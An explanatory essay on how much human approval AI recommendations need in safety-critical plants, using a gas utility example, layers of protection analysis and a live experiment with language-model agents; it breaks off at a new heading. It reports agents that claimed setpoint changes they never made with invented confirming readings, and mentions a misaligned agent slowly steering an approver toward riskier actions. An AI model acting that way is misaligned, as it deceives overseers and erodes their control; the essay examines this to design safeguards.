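A signed permit may not prevent an accident if the information behind it does not reach the people operating the equipment. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that fuel escaping from the pump probably caused the first explosion in a disaster that killed 167 people. It found serious failures in how the platform ran its permits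 and handed work over between shifts. An AI assistant might help by finding the open permit before anyone starts the pump, while a person still decides whether to start it.

### Aviation and nuclear regulators on AI

US airline rules probably don't allow AI to replace the second inspector. An airline must use a "person" who is appropriately certificated and properly trained, which is hard to read as including software. A mechanic or inspector may still use AI, for example to find a crack in an image, but a person must do the required inspection.

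The AI Act's detailed requirements do not apply directly to some products, including aircraft. Instead, the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 108* require the Commission to take those requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Similarly, for factory equipment, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery law, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026). Neither set of amendments settles whether a person must approve each maintenance action.

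The specialist agencies have also sorted AI by how much authority people keep. The EU aviation safety agency's 2024 guidance distinguishes AI that assists a person, AI that works in a team with a person, and advanced automation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 uses a longer scale, from AI that gives a human decision-maker insight to AI that decides without human intervention. The plan suggests that more autonomous systems may need more regulatory scrutiny. Both schemes allow, at least in principle, for systems that act before anyone approves, so they fit graded approval better than universal approval.

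### What a person can add

CISA and its partners list context as the first benefit of keeping people in the loop. The dispatcher at the gas utility might remember that the gauge at station 14 sticks in cold weather, or that a resident called yesterday about a smell. If neither fact is in the assistant's data, the dispatcher could doubt its statement that "pressure is normal" even when it looks well supported on the screen.

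This advantage is shrinking. A utility can give a language model its technicians' notes and transcripts of customer calls, and the model can read years of them far faster than a dispatcher can. The dispatcher then contributes mainly what nobody wrote down. Being on site doesn't guarantee good judgment either. The Atmos technician who told a Jackson homeowner that he was "safe" had investigated the smell himself. The argument that people have more context is therefore strongest for old or unusual equipment with poor records, and weaker for a modern site where the company records nearly everything.

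A more durable argument is that people can check the equipment physically. The agencies advise companies to train staff to test AI output against other sources, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. A second gauge, or a technician who hears gas escaping, could reveal a stuck sensor that a dispatcher cannot detect by rereading the same number.

An approval rule would therefore be stronger if it stated what the approver must check. The utility might allow a deferral at station 14 only after the dispatcher has seen a recent reading from a second gauge. A deferral is harder to verify than a lockout. The technician at the mixer can check that the power is off before climbing in, but the best way to check that station 14 is sound is to make the visit that the assistant recommends postponing. If the dispatcher insists on that check every time, the recommendation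 saves no visits. In practice, approvers will have to rely on evidence that is easier to get, and the second gauge must be separate enough from the first that one fault does not affect both gauges.

Approval also does nothing about recommendations that an AI system fails to make. If the assistant should have flagged the worn regulator but didn't, the dispatcher has no request to review. Supporters can meet part of this objection by having people set the normal inspection schedule and requiring approval for every departure from it. The assistant could then propose extra visits, but a scheduled visit would not be cancelled just because the assistant recommended nothing. This would protect station 14 if the scheduled visit came soon enough, but it would not help with a fault that appeared the day after a visit and that only the assistant could have detected.

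### Accountability and the person who takes the blame

The remaining argument is that someone must be accountable for the decision. A named dispatcher can explain to investigators what was on the screen, what else they knew and why they agreed. According to the expert quoted in the trade press, most utilities could not reconstruct an AI system's reasons afterwards. People who expect to explain a decision also have a reason to make it carefully. CISA and its partners recommend clear roles for everyone involved, and logs that identify the AI separately from any human user. With such logs, investigators at station 14 could see which steps the assistant took and which the dispatcher took.

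Madeleine Clare Elish raised an influential objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, despite having had little control over it, and that this protects the system and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. They then cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the reactor core melted. The operators made serious mistakes, but the panel light was misleading. A dispatcher who approves a deferral because of a stuck sensor could be in much the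 same position.

In a later, less clear-cut case, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company and charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was plainly careless, but the NTSB also criticized Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers. The NTSB had warned for years that people are bad at monitoring automated systems.

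Companies can create the same problem through ordinary incentives. McClune's *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* (2026) argues that the law calls for a person who can override the AI, but the systems around that person penalize them for doing so. It also describes companies that dismissed senior staff and then rehired them as contractors to supervise the software that had replaced them. This opinion piece does not measure how common this is, but the worry is reasonable. A contractor paid per recommendation processed who needs the contract renewed has little reason to send crews on visits that usually turn out to be unnecessary. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a related warning that people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is looking over it.

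Supporters can reply that Elish's objection applies to responsibility without control, and that the older safety rules give workers that control. A technician with a lock on the mixer can keep it from starting. OSHA also requires the employer to provide the locks, write the procedures, train the staff and inspect the arrangements every year. Similarly, aviation law keeps the airline responsible for its aircraft when it hires a contractor to maintain them. A worker can therefore be accountable for one decision while the company remains accountable for the conditions in which the worker made it.

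For the dispatcher at station 14, those conditions would include evidence from outside the assistant, enough time to consider it, and the power to send a crew without being penalized if the visit proves unnecessary. The company would also have to remain liable for a bad recommendation that the dispatcher had approved. This answers Elish's objection for decisions that allow hours or days. It does not work for a valve that opens within seconds on a false reading, because no one has time to judge the command. Supporters of universal approval would then have to keep the AI from controlling that valve. If the company lets the AI control it anyway, naming a supervisor in the log only determines who will be blamed.

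## The case for grading approval by consequence

Supporters of graded approval think that checking should increase with the harm an error could do. The dispatcher at the gas utility would spend seconds on the wording of a weekly update, several minutes on a deferral at station 14, and much longer on a request to disable an interlock. Like supporters of universal approval, they think a person must consent to some actions, but they object to spreading that person's attention over every safety-relevant action, including many where an error would do little damage.

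Suppose the assistant makes 300 recommendations a day that affect equipment, and the dispatcher has four hours to review them. Requiring approval for all 300 leaves 48 seconds for each, while requiring it for only the 20 most dangerous leaves 12 minutes for each, which is long enough to call a technician or check a second gauge. The expected-loss rule also supports concentrating on the most dangerous recommendations, since a review is worth more when it can prevent a larger loss.

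The utility could hire more dispatchers instead, but Singapore's framework for AI agents treats continuous review of every workflow as impractical at scale, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*. IMDA, the Singaporean agency responsible for the framework, asks companies to define checkpoints that need human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the oversight still works.

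### Different levels for different parts of a task

The idea of grading automation long predates AI agents. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. A designer can set each function anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. At station 14, software could collect the pressure readings and estimate the regulator's condition by itself, while the dispatcher still chose whether to defer the visit. Software could then update the schedule.

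The paper applies a ten-level scale, which Sheridan helped develop in the 1970s, to the choice of action. At level 5, the computer acts only if the person approves, which puts a human in the loop. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead, which is close to having a human on the loop.

Parasuraman and colleagues made the consequences of wrong decisions a secondary test, alongside the automation's reliability. They asked designers to look first at how a given level of automation would affect the people working with it. This order matters at Station 14. If software handles the first two functions completely, keeping the dispatcher in charge of the third helps much less, because the dispatcher may see only the assistant's summary.

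*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) applies a similar scale to current AI agents but names each level after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
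| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants consent to a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency stop |

The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. So a better model doesn't by itself justify less approval at station 14, although it may provide some of the evidence for it.

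The framework also recommends the approver role for tasks with many lower-stakes decisions, where a mistake carries no significant risk. For high-stakes work that requires expertise, it recommends that the user be the operator. This conflicts with the view that an approval gate is the strongest form of human control. When a utility needs to disable an interlock, an engineer should probably work out the plan and use the assistant to look things up, because a person who only accepts or rejects a finished proposal may never consider the alternatives.

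The level of approval should also depend on the AI's autonomy, not only on the consequences of failure. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (UK ONR) and the United States (US NRC) sort AI systems on a grid by the significance of a failure and the AI's autonomy. Where failure could seriously affect safety but people can verify the output before acting on it, they call for a robust verification process. An AI system that helps plan the maintenance of safety equipment might fall in this group. Where people may not be able to verify the output in time, as with AI-optimized control and protection, either the AI has to work properly or more robust components have to limit the damage. The document is not a requirement or official guidance, but its grid is useful because it puts the station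 14 deferral and a fast-moving valve in different groups.

### What software developers already do

Many developers of coding agents have put approval gates at the dangerous steps. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) examines 50 designs from the Loop Library, a public catalogue. Each design, or "loop," gives an agent a goal, a way to check its work and a rule for stopping, so that a programmer doesn't have to prompt every step.

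Macedo classified the 50 loops by hand and found human approval in 36 percent, mostly where an action was destructive, affected a live system, involved money or had external effects. Only one loop relied mainly on a person to check the work. In 70 percent, the main check was an automatic test or a fixed rule. These developers mostly left routine checking to software and reserved human approval for steps that could do lasting harm, as supporters of graded approval recommend.

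The study shows that graded approval is practical to design, but not that it prevents accidents. Macedo did not run the loops or count the errors that approvers stopped, and the catalogue is not a random sample. A person also starts 78 percent of the loops, so someone is often nearby when they run. Coding agents have another advantage over the station 14 assistant because they can often test a change within minutes and restore the old version if the test fails. No such test can confirm that a regulator will last until Thursday.

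*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes two common alternatives to requiring approval before an action. The agent can act and then show a person the result before continuing, or it can run alone until it meets a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. Companies can choose a different pattern for each task and tool. They can also set organization-wide rules that individual projects cannot override. Such rules would prevent a busy district office from quietly dropping the approval requirement for deferrals.

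### A ladder of approval for the gas utility

A full scheme has to specify more than who clicks "accept." The table gives one possible version for the gas utility. In the table, operating limits are the range of values and rates of change within which equipment may run. Isolation means cutting equipment off from its gas or power supply, usually so that people can work on it. Return to service means starting it again afterwards.

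| Action | Who approves | Independent evidence | If nobody answers | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email draft | The person who sends it | None required | The draft stays unsent | Normal email archive |
| Internal record | Nobody beforehand; a planner reviews a sample | The latest technician's note or manual reading | The entry stays marked "unreviewed," and scheduling software ignores it | Planner checks 1 entry in 20 |
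| Work-order priority | Maintenance planner, if the change lowers the priority | Inspection history and a second condition measurement | The old priority and deadline stand | Log both priorities; compare a sample with what technicians find |
| Field dispatch | Dispatcher; also a supervisor if there is an open leak or a reported smell | A recent reading from a second gauge, plus customer reports | A planned visit goes ahead; an urgent request goes to the on-call supervisor | Log the evidence and decision; visit a random sample of deferred sites on the original date |
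| Setpoint change within operating limits | Control-room operator, except for very small changes that an engineer has authorized in advance | Agreement between two separate pressure sensors | The setpoint stays where it is | Log every change and the running total; review trends weekly |
| Isolation, interlock bypass or return to service | An authorized engineer and the person in charge at the site | A physical check of the equipment, including locks and gauges | Work does not start, and the equipment stays in its safe state | Review every case |

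The first row requires almost nothing, while the last row rules out both automatic approval and sampling. Like lockout and other older safety rules, the last row also gives someone at the equipment a veto.

In the rows between them, the need for approval depends on the direction of the change. The assistant can raise the priority of a repair without asking, because the worst likely result is a wasted trip. It needs approval to lower the priority, because that may leave a worn regulator in place for another month. If both changes required approval, the planner would spend as much time reviewing the harmless ones as the dangerous ones.

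The evidence column probably matters more than the approver's job title. Adding senior approvers without adding evidence would slow the process and make it look more careful, but it would not reduce error.

The utility, rather than the assistant, should also assign actions to rows in advance and enforce the assignment in separate software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* acknowledges that an agent may have trouble identifying which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If the assistant made the assignments, it could misjudge the station and also classify the resulting recommendation as needing no review.

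### What happens when nobody answers

Approvers take breaks, change shifts and miss messages, so every approval step needs a default for when no one responds. A good default takes the safer course for the equipment. If no one answers a request to defer a visit to station 14, the crew goes on the original date.

"Do nothing without approval" would be a bad default for the opposite recommendation. If the assistant recommends sending a crew tonight because the pressure is rising, the crew should go even if nobody replies. The request could go to the on-call supervisor after ten minutes and trigger the visit after another ten. With the earlier figures of $300 for a needless trip and $50,000 for a missed fault, sending the crew is cheaper whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds 0.6 percent. A limited time to veto, as at level 6 of the older scale, is reasonable here because sending the crew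 is the cautious choice.

Some requests, such as closing station 14's valve in winter, have no clearly safer default, so the utility can't rely on a timer to settle them. It would have to decide beforehand at what pressure and temperature the risk of overpressure outweighs the loss of heating, and make sure that someone qualified is always on call.

The deadline also has to leave time to act. If a crew would leave for station 14 at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, a request to defer the visit might expire at 4 p.m. on Monday, while the dispatcher can still assign a van. Approvals should expire as well. A dispatcher who accepts a deferral on Monday has judged Monday's readings, so software should not reuse that approval on Friday to postpone the visit again.

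The log should record unanswered requests separately from approvals. Of the loops that Macedo studied, 74 percent named the different ways a run could end, such as success, "blocked" or "exhausted," and Macedo's rule is that an error or an exhausted budget never counts as success. Similarly, a utility that recorded unanswered requests as approvals would overstate how much checking its dispatchers did. If it recorded them separately and found that 40 percent went unanswered, it would know that it had too few people reviewing requests or was sending them too many.

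### How a task earns less approval

A graded scheme should let a task move to lighter approval when the assistant proves reliable at it. The utility can test this in a trial period during which the assistant makes recommendations but cannot change anything. Crews visit station 14 and the other stations on the original dates, and the utility compares their findings with the assistant's recommendations. These trials cost little because the crews would have gone anyway.

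Even a perfect record leaves some doubt, because a flawed assistant can be lucky. If its true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This upper limit has 95 percent confidence, so an assistant with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of a clean record.

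| Trials without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A clean record of 300 trials would be fairly strong evidence against the earlier example's 2 percent error rate, since an assistant with that rate would pass only about once in 400 attempts. But the record would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 1 percent, which is far too high for dispatch. The earlier threshold for skipping review of a deferral was 0.03 percent, and showing that the assistant meets it would take 10,000 clean trials. A utility with 100 stations, each receiving 12 deferral recommendations a year, would need more than eight years to collect them. The 5 percent threshold for emails requires only 60 clean drafts, which one office could produce in a week.

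One error does not have to end the process, but it increases the number of trials needed. With one error in n trials, the upper limit becomes about 4.7/n, so the utility would need about 475 trials to support a limit of 1 percent. The utility should also find out what went wrong. A misread date may be easy to fix, but a healthy rating for a failed regulator suggests that the assistant has missed something basic about the equipment.

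The calculation only works if someone learns in each trial whether the assistant was right, so a deferral doesn't count as correct just because no accident followed. In the earlier example, 1 in 200 wrong deferrals led to an explosion, so an assistant that was wrong 2 percent of the time would make six errors in 300 deferrals and still have a 97 percent chance of causing no explosion. The ladder includes visits to a random sample of deferred sites because, once the assistant starts cancelling visits, the utility can no longer rely on routine visits to check its recommendations.

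The trials must also be independent, and at a gas utility they often won't be. Three hundred deferrals in one mild summer are weak evidence about winter, and stations with the same type of sensor share its flaws. The formula used earlier for AI models that make similar errors gives a rough estimate of the effect. With a correlation of only 0.05 between trials, 300 of them provide about as much evidence as 19 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1 percent to about 15 percent.

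Trials can also miss rare conditions. If a sensor is stuck in 1 of every 1,000 cases, there is a 74 percent chance that 300 trials will include none of them. The utility could feed the assistant frozen readings to test whether it detects the fault. It should count those tests separately, because mixing them with thousands of easy cases would hide a poor result.

The count restarts when the model is updated, because the clean record describes the old model. An update that improves the assistant on average can still make it worse at recognizing a stuck sensor. The count also restarts when the plant changes, because new regulators, a different brand of sensor or a new housing estate can create situations that the old trials did not cover. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a similar rule for its "autonomy certificates," in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent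 may operate. A certificate lapses when the agent's model, tools or environment change, although a minor update could go through a faster renewal.

Restarting the count with each model update limits how low an error rate the utility can demonstrate. At 1,200 deferrals a year, updating the model every three months gives it 300 trials per version, so live trials could never support a claim of an error rate below 1 percent, however many years the program ran. The utility could keep each version in service longer, but it would give up the improvements in newer ones. It could also run each new version on stored cases with known outcomes, which takes hours instead of years. Stored cases are good for catching updates that make the assistant worse, but they represent the plant as it used to be, and they become less informative if the developer has tuned the model on them.

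Some tasks should never move to lighter approval this way. If a utility returns equipment to service 20 times a year, 300 trials would take 15 years. If an error there could kill someone and the company wants an error rate of 1 in a million, it would need 3 million trials without an error. For such tasks, a good record is a reason to keep using the assistant as an adviser, but it can't show that the engineer is unnecessary.

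### When the grades put hazards in the wrong order

Graded approval depends on ranking actions correctly by risk, and companies often rank them with a risk matrix. This table assigns a priority, such as low, medium or high, to each combination of a hazard's likelihood and severity ratings. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 percent. It can also give a smaller risk the higher rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

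For example, suppose a matrix has two levels of likelihood, divided at 50 percent, and two levels of severity, divided at $50,000.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% (low) | $55,000 (high) | Medium | $11,000 |
| B | 40% (low) | $35,000 (low) | Low | $14,000 |

The matrix ranks hazard A above hazard B, although B has the larger expected loss. B is near the top of both low categories, but the matrix doesn't show where a hazard falls within a category. A utility using this matrix would require more approval for A, the smaller risk.

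The problem is worst when the more severe hazards tend to be the less likely ones. Cox found that a matrix can then be "worse than useless." As the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains, a company could do better by ranking its hazards at random. Gas networks plausibly fit this pattern, since they have many small faults and very few explosions.

Supporters of graded approval can partly answer this objection. The gas utility's ladder sorts actions mainly by the worst harm they could plausibly do and whether anyone could undo it, rather than by likelihood multiplied by severity, so it avoids this kind of reversal. However, it wastes some attention on terrible errors that almost never happen. Where a company has decent estimates of likelihood and loss, it can skip the categories and apply the expected-loss rule directly, with a separate limit on the risk of death.

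Cox's other criticisms are harder to answer. A ladder, like a matrix, can give very different risks the same rating. "Field dispatch" covers both repainting the fence at station 14 and attending an open gas leak. The utility can reduce this problem by dividing the category according to what the equipment contains and whether there is an open fault. Cox also found that ratings depend on subjective judgment, so different users may rate the same risk in opposite ways. Factual questions that planners can check, such as whether a customer has reported a smell, should produce more agreement than asking whether a deferral is a "moderate" risk. Neither change helps if the utility has misjudged what the action can cause.

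People can also disagree about which losses matter. Automation World's *Quick Take* (2026) describes a factory where AI predicts that a critical machine will probably fail. The maintenance team wants to shut it down, production has orders to fill, supply chain staff expect a three-day wait for parts, and finance wants the cheapest option. Each team could place the same work order at a different level. The ladder should therefore name the approver before a dispute starts. If people could be hurt, the approver should not be someone whose bonus depends on keeping the machine running.

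### Splitting a large action into small ones

An approval ladder applied to each action separately also has a loophole. If software may raise a pressure setpoint by up to 1 percent without approval, 20 such changes can raise it by 22 percent. Each step is trivial, but nobody has approved the total increase. Operating limits should keep the pressure from reaching a dangerous value, but an operator could still have refused the final setting.

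Deferrals can accumulate in the same way. Atmos left the Jackson leaks unrepaired for at least eight weeks, the equivalent of eight one-week deferrals. An assistant could cause a similar delay without bad intentions, because it may recommend another deferral each Monday if the reading still looks stable.

The usual remedy is to apply the threshold to the total change since a person last gave approval. The utility could require the operator's consent once the setpoint had moved 2 percent from the last approved value, however many steps that took. It could measure a delay from the visit's original date, let the dispatcher approve the first week, and require a supervisor's approval for the second and an inspection for anything longer. The total should be tracked for each piece of equipment, not for each AI system, because two systems with separate allowances could move the same valve twice as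 far.

Bundling changes for approval can hide a dangerous one. If the assistant presents 40 work-order changes at once, 39 may be harmless and one may dangerously postpone a repair at station 14. The whole bundle should require the same approval as its most dangerous change, or the software should separate that change from the rest.

A running total still misses harm that shows up in a different system. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of an AI system that analyzes maintenance data for a nuclear plant's turbine and identifies work that the plant could reduce. Although the turbine is not itself a safety system, less maintenance could make it shut down unexpectedly more often. The reactor would then shut down too, placing extra demands on the systems that protect it. No single cancelled task would reveal this, so someone would have to watch the number of shutdowns over months and have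 the authority to restore the old maintenance schedule.

An AI agent might also exploit the loophole deliberately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the possibility that a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive approver to accept riskier actions. Cumulative limits would make this harder, because the agent could not avoid the threshold by asking for less each time. But the software that tracks the total would have to be something the agent cannot change, and it would have to block the next step automatically once the total reached the limit.

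## The case for relying on engineered limits and automatic checks

Supporters of engineered limits think the other two views rely too much on a person clicking "accept." An approval gate is a procedural safeguard, so it works only if someone follows the procedure carefully every time. A pressure limit built into station 14 works just as well at 3 a.m. or on the dispatcher's first day. These supporters would rather the gas utility spend its money on making dangerous actions impossible than on having a person reject them.

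Chemical plants already work this way to some extent. HSE's guidance on control systems calls for a hierarchy of measures, including inherently safe designs that avoid the hazard, and favors simple technical solutions over complex ones. It covers interlocks and also trips, which detect that equipment is leaving its safe limits and bring it back to a safe state. An interlock applies to commands from both operators and control systems, so at station 14 it would stop a dangerous setpoint change even if the dispatcher had approved it.

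### Counting protection layers

Engineers use layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to compare safeguards. Several chemical companies developed versions of it in the 1990s, and the first textbook appeared in 2001. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), written in part by two of the textbook's principal authors, estimates that engineers have probably carried out several million analyses.

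An analysis follows one accident scenario at a time. It starts with how often something goes wrong, such as a command that would put too much pressure in a pipe. A protection layer is an independent safeguard that can stop the accident sequence when earlier safeguards fail. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it does not work when needed. The engineer multiplies these together:

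**accidents per year = hazardous events per year × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …**

For example, if a hazardous event happens once every ten years and two layers each fail once in 100 demands, an accident should happen about once in 100,000 years. The company adds layers if this exceeds the highest frequency it will accept.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, which Bridges and colleagues call the most important rule. Each layer must also be fast and strong enough to stop the accident, and the company must maintain it and confirm by testing that it is as reliable as claimed. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) adds that a layer must "detect – think – do" without relying on any other safeguard. A gas detector that rings a bell in an empty building doesn't count as a layer, because nobody acts on it.

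### Why a person usually counts for a factor of ten

HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten when it is needed. It accepts that exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training might reduce this to one time in a hundred, but no lower. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company can normally claim that an alarm and the operator's response reduce a risk by a factor of up to ten. To claim more, it must treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a stricter standard.

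Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, explain where the 0.1 comes from. Under the best working conditions, they would expect a person to fail about 5 percent of the time, which they round up to 10 percent. This figure applies only if the operator has a clear alarm, a written guide to the response and initial training. If the company relies on drills to prove the response, the operator must also practice it about once a year. The operator normally needs at least 20 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and act, although some companies accept five or ten minutes when everything happens in the control room. Specialists sometimes justify 0.01 when the operator has more than 40 minutes and better equipment. However, fatigue alone can multiply error rates by up to 20, which would turn a 5 percent failure rate into almost certain failure.

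Drills take little time. In Bridges and Clark's example of a plant with 20 operators and 130 alarm responses, testing every operator on every response once a year takes 2,600 ten-minute drills, or about 1 percent of the operators' working time. Yet Bridges and colleagues report that most companies they deal with still have no program for testing how people respond to critical alarms. Under LOPA's rules, those companies can't claim even the factor of ten.

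In one important respect, approving an AI recommendation is harder than answering an alarm. An alarm signals a problem, but a request to approve "the visit can wait" looks the same whether the recommendation is right or wrong. The dispatcher may also see 99 sound recommendations for every hazardous one. The 0.1 figure comes from responses to alarms, so it is probably generous for an approver.

A 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England shows why regulators want safeguards beyond an attentive operator. A gasoline tank overflowed, and the explosions and fire injured 43 people and cost about £1 billion. Before the fire, according to Chambers, tank filling relied on operators both to control the process and to reduce its risks. Afterwards, there was also an electromechanical system as a final layer of protection. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses* reports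 that a task group on standards suggested using LOPA to decide how reliable such systems should be.

### How much protection an approver leaves to find

Suppose the AI assistant makes 50 safety-relevant setpoint recommendations a year for the utility's stations, and 1 percent of them, or 0.5 a year, would cause dangerous overpressure. An approver who misses one in ten of these (a PFD of 0.1) lets through 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. If the utility accepts no more than 0.0001 such accidents a year, it needs other layers to reduce the rate another 500-fold.

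The table adds a relief valve that vents excess gas and a separate shut-off valve.

| Protection so far | PFD of the added layer | Hazardous events left per year | About one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.5 | 2 years |
| Approver | 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 years |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Separate shut-off valve | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
| **Utility's limit** | | **0.0001** | **10,000 years** |

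The utility meets its limit with all three layers. Without the approver, the frequency would be 0.0005, five times the limit. But the utility could get the same tenfold reduction from a shut-off valve with a PFD of 0.01. It would then meet the limit without reviewing any of the 50 recommendations, which is what supporters of this view want.

The engineered layers can also be less reliable than they look. A relief valve often has a manual valve on either side so that technicians can isolate it for maintenance. If someone leaves one closed, the relief valve can't vent. Several companies found that this had happened to 1 to 4 percent of their relief valves, even though tags indicated that the manual valves were open. Bridges and colleagues therefore recommend a PFD of 0.1 for such a relief valve until audits or better equipment justify a lower one. Using that figure in the table raises the final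 result to 0.0005, which again exceeds the limit.

### When the approver sees only the AI's account

The 0.1 figure also applies only if the approver can detect the error independently. Chambers gives the example of an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm. If a fault in the control system could cause the accident, the same fault could also hide it. In that case, HSE would give the operator no credit in a LOPA study.

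A dispatcher whose only evidence about station 14 is the AI assistant's account is in the same position. Under Chambers's test, the dispatcher can think and act but relies on the assistant to detect. The dispatcher could also detect if there were evidence from elsewhere, such as a second gauge.

Even partial dependence lets many more hazardous recommendations through. Suppose half of the 0.5 hazardous recommendations a year come from bad data that the approver also sees and never questions, and the approver stops 90 percent of the other half. Then 0.25 + 0.025 = 0.275 hazardous recommendations a year get past the approver, more than five times the 0.05 in the table.

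Adding approvers may not help. Bridges and Clark allow a company to count a work group only once in a scenario, and they include supervisors in the group because trust builds quickly between colleagues. Having a supervisor approve after the dispatcher would therefore not reduce 0.05 to 0.005. They also usually treat operations and maintenance staff as one group, so the dispatcher might not count at all if a technician's mistaken note had misled the assistant. In *LOPA and Human Reliability*, an earlier version of the paper, Bridges (2010) calls it "nearly impossible" to credit a human response when human error is one of the causes.

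### A test plant where software checked every command

In a 2026 experiment in South Korea, Joo and Kim put language models in charge of real equipment within engineered limits (*Narrow and Deep*, 2026). They used a test plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research that dries and conditions the air in a chamber. The plant consists of commercial equipment, and several research groups use it every day.

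Much of the study measured how knowledge of the plant affects an AI agent's judgment. The researchers gave four open-weight models nine tasks based on the plant's records. When the models were also given a text about the plant's sensors, connections and past problems, the share of trials in which they avoided the most tempting mistake rose from about 60 to 80 percent. They still made that mistake in about a fifth of trials, so the researchers had good reason to add checks that did not depend on the agent's understanding.

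In the live runs, an agent could change the plant only through a "safety layer," a piece of software that checked each command in this order:

1. Does this run allow changes to this setpoint?
2. Is the new value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person changed anything on the plant recently?
4. Does the change respect the absolute limits, the maximum step, the hourly and cumulative limits, and the waiting time between changes?

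If a command passed, the software wrote the new value to the controller and read it back to confirm the change. It logged every command, including those it refused.

In eight runs, the agent had to raise the dew point (a measure of moisture) of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with about 750 billion parameters, performed both tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed the dew-point task.

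| Result across 14 live runs | Commands |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 36 |
| Refused because the run did not allow that setpoint | 15 |
| Refused because of the cumulative limit | 9 |
| Refused because the step was too large | 1 |
| **Total** | **61** |

The plant reached its target in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded within 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs succeeded in about an hour. The other two temperature runs started with an unusually warm chamber. In one, the agent issued no commands for more than three hours, and the safety layer's rules ended the other after five refusals in a row, so neither shows whether the target was achievable.

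The safety layer refused 25 of 61 commands, which makes the agents look more reckless than they were. The researchers had told them the goal but not which setpoint they could change or how far, so they had to learn the rules from the refusals. Eleven of the 15 commands for a forbidden setpoint concerned the chilled water, which the plant's own instructions advise adjusting together with the supply air. An experienced approver might have accepted those changes, but the safety layer refused them all because they exceeded the agent's authority.

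The agents' reports were much less reliable than the safety layer. In at least four runs, agents reported setpoint changes they had never made. In one temperature run, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with readings that supposedly confirmed the new value. Twice it found that the setpoint had not changed and attributed the difference to the plant.

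Depending on the run, 24 to 68 percent of GLM-5.2's factual claims had no support in the evidence available to it when it made them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which read data from the plant before every response, the share was 4 to 19 percent. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and newer models may well report more accurately. Joo and Kim want the safety layer's log, rather than the agent's account, to be the official record, and this recommendation does not depend on how accurately newer models report.

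The false reports also show that the safety layer, which can only refuse actions, does not protect against an agent that does nothing. In a test chamber, three hours of inaction only wasted time, but the same delay could cause an accident at a plant that urgently needed cooling. A separate alarm would have to detect that the temperature was not changing. The study covered only one plant and 14 runs, none of which tested how the limits would work with a deliberately stuck sensor.

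### A simple controller behind a complex one

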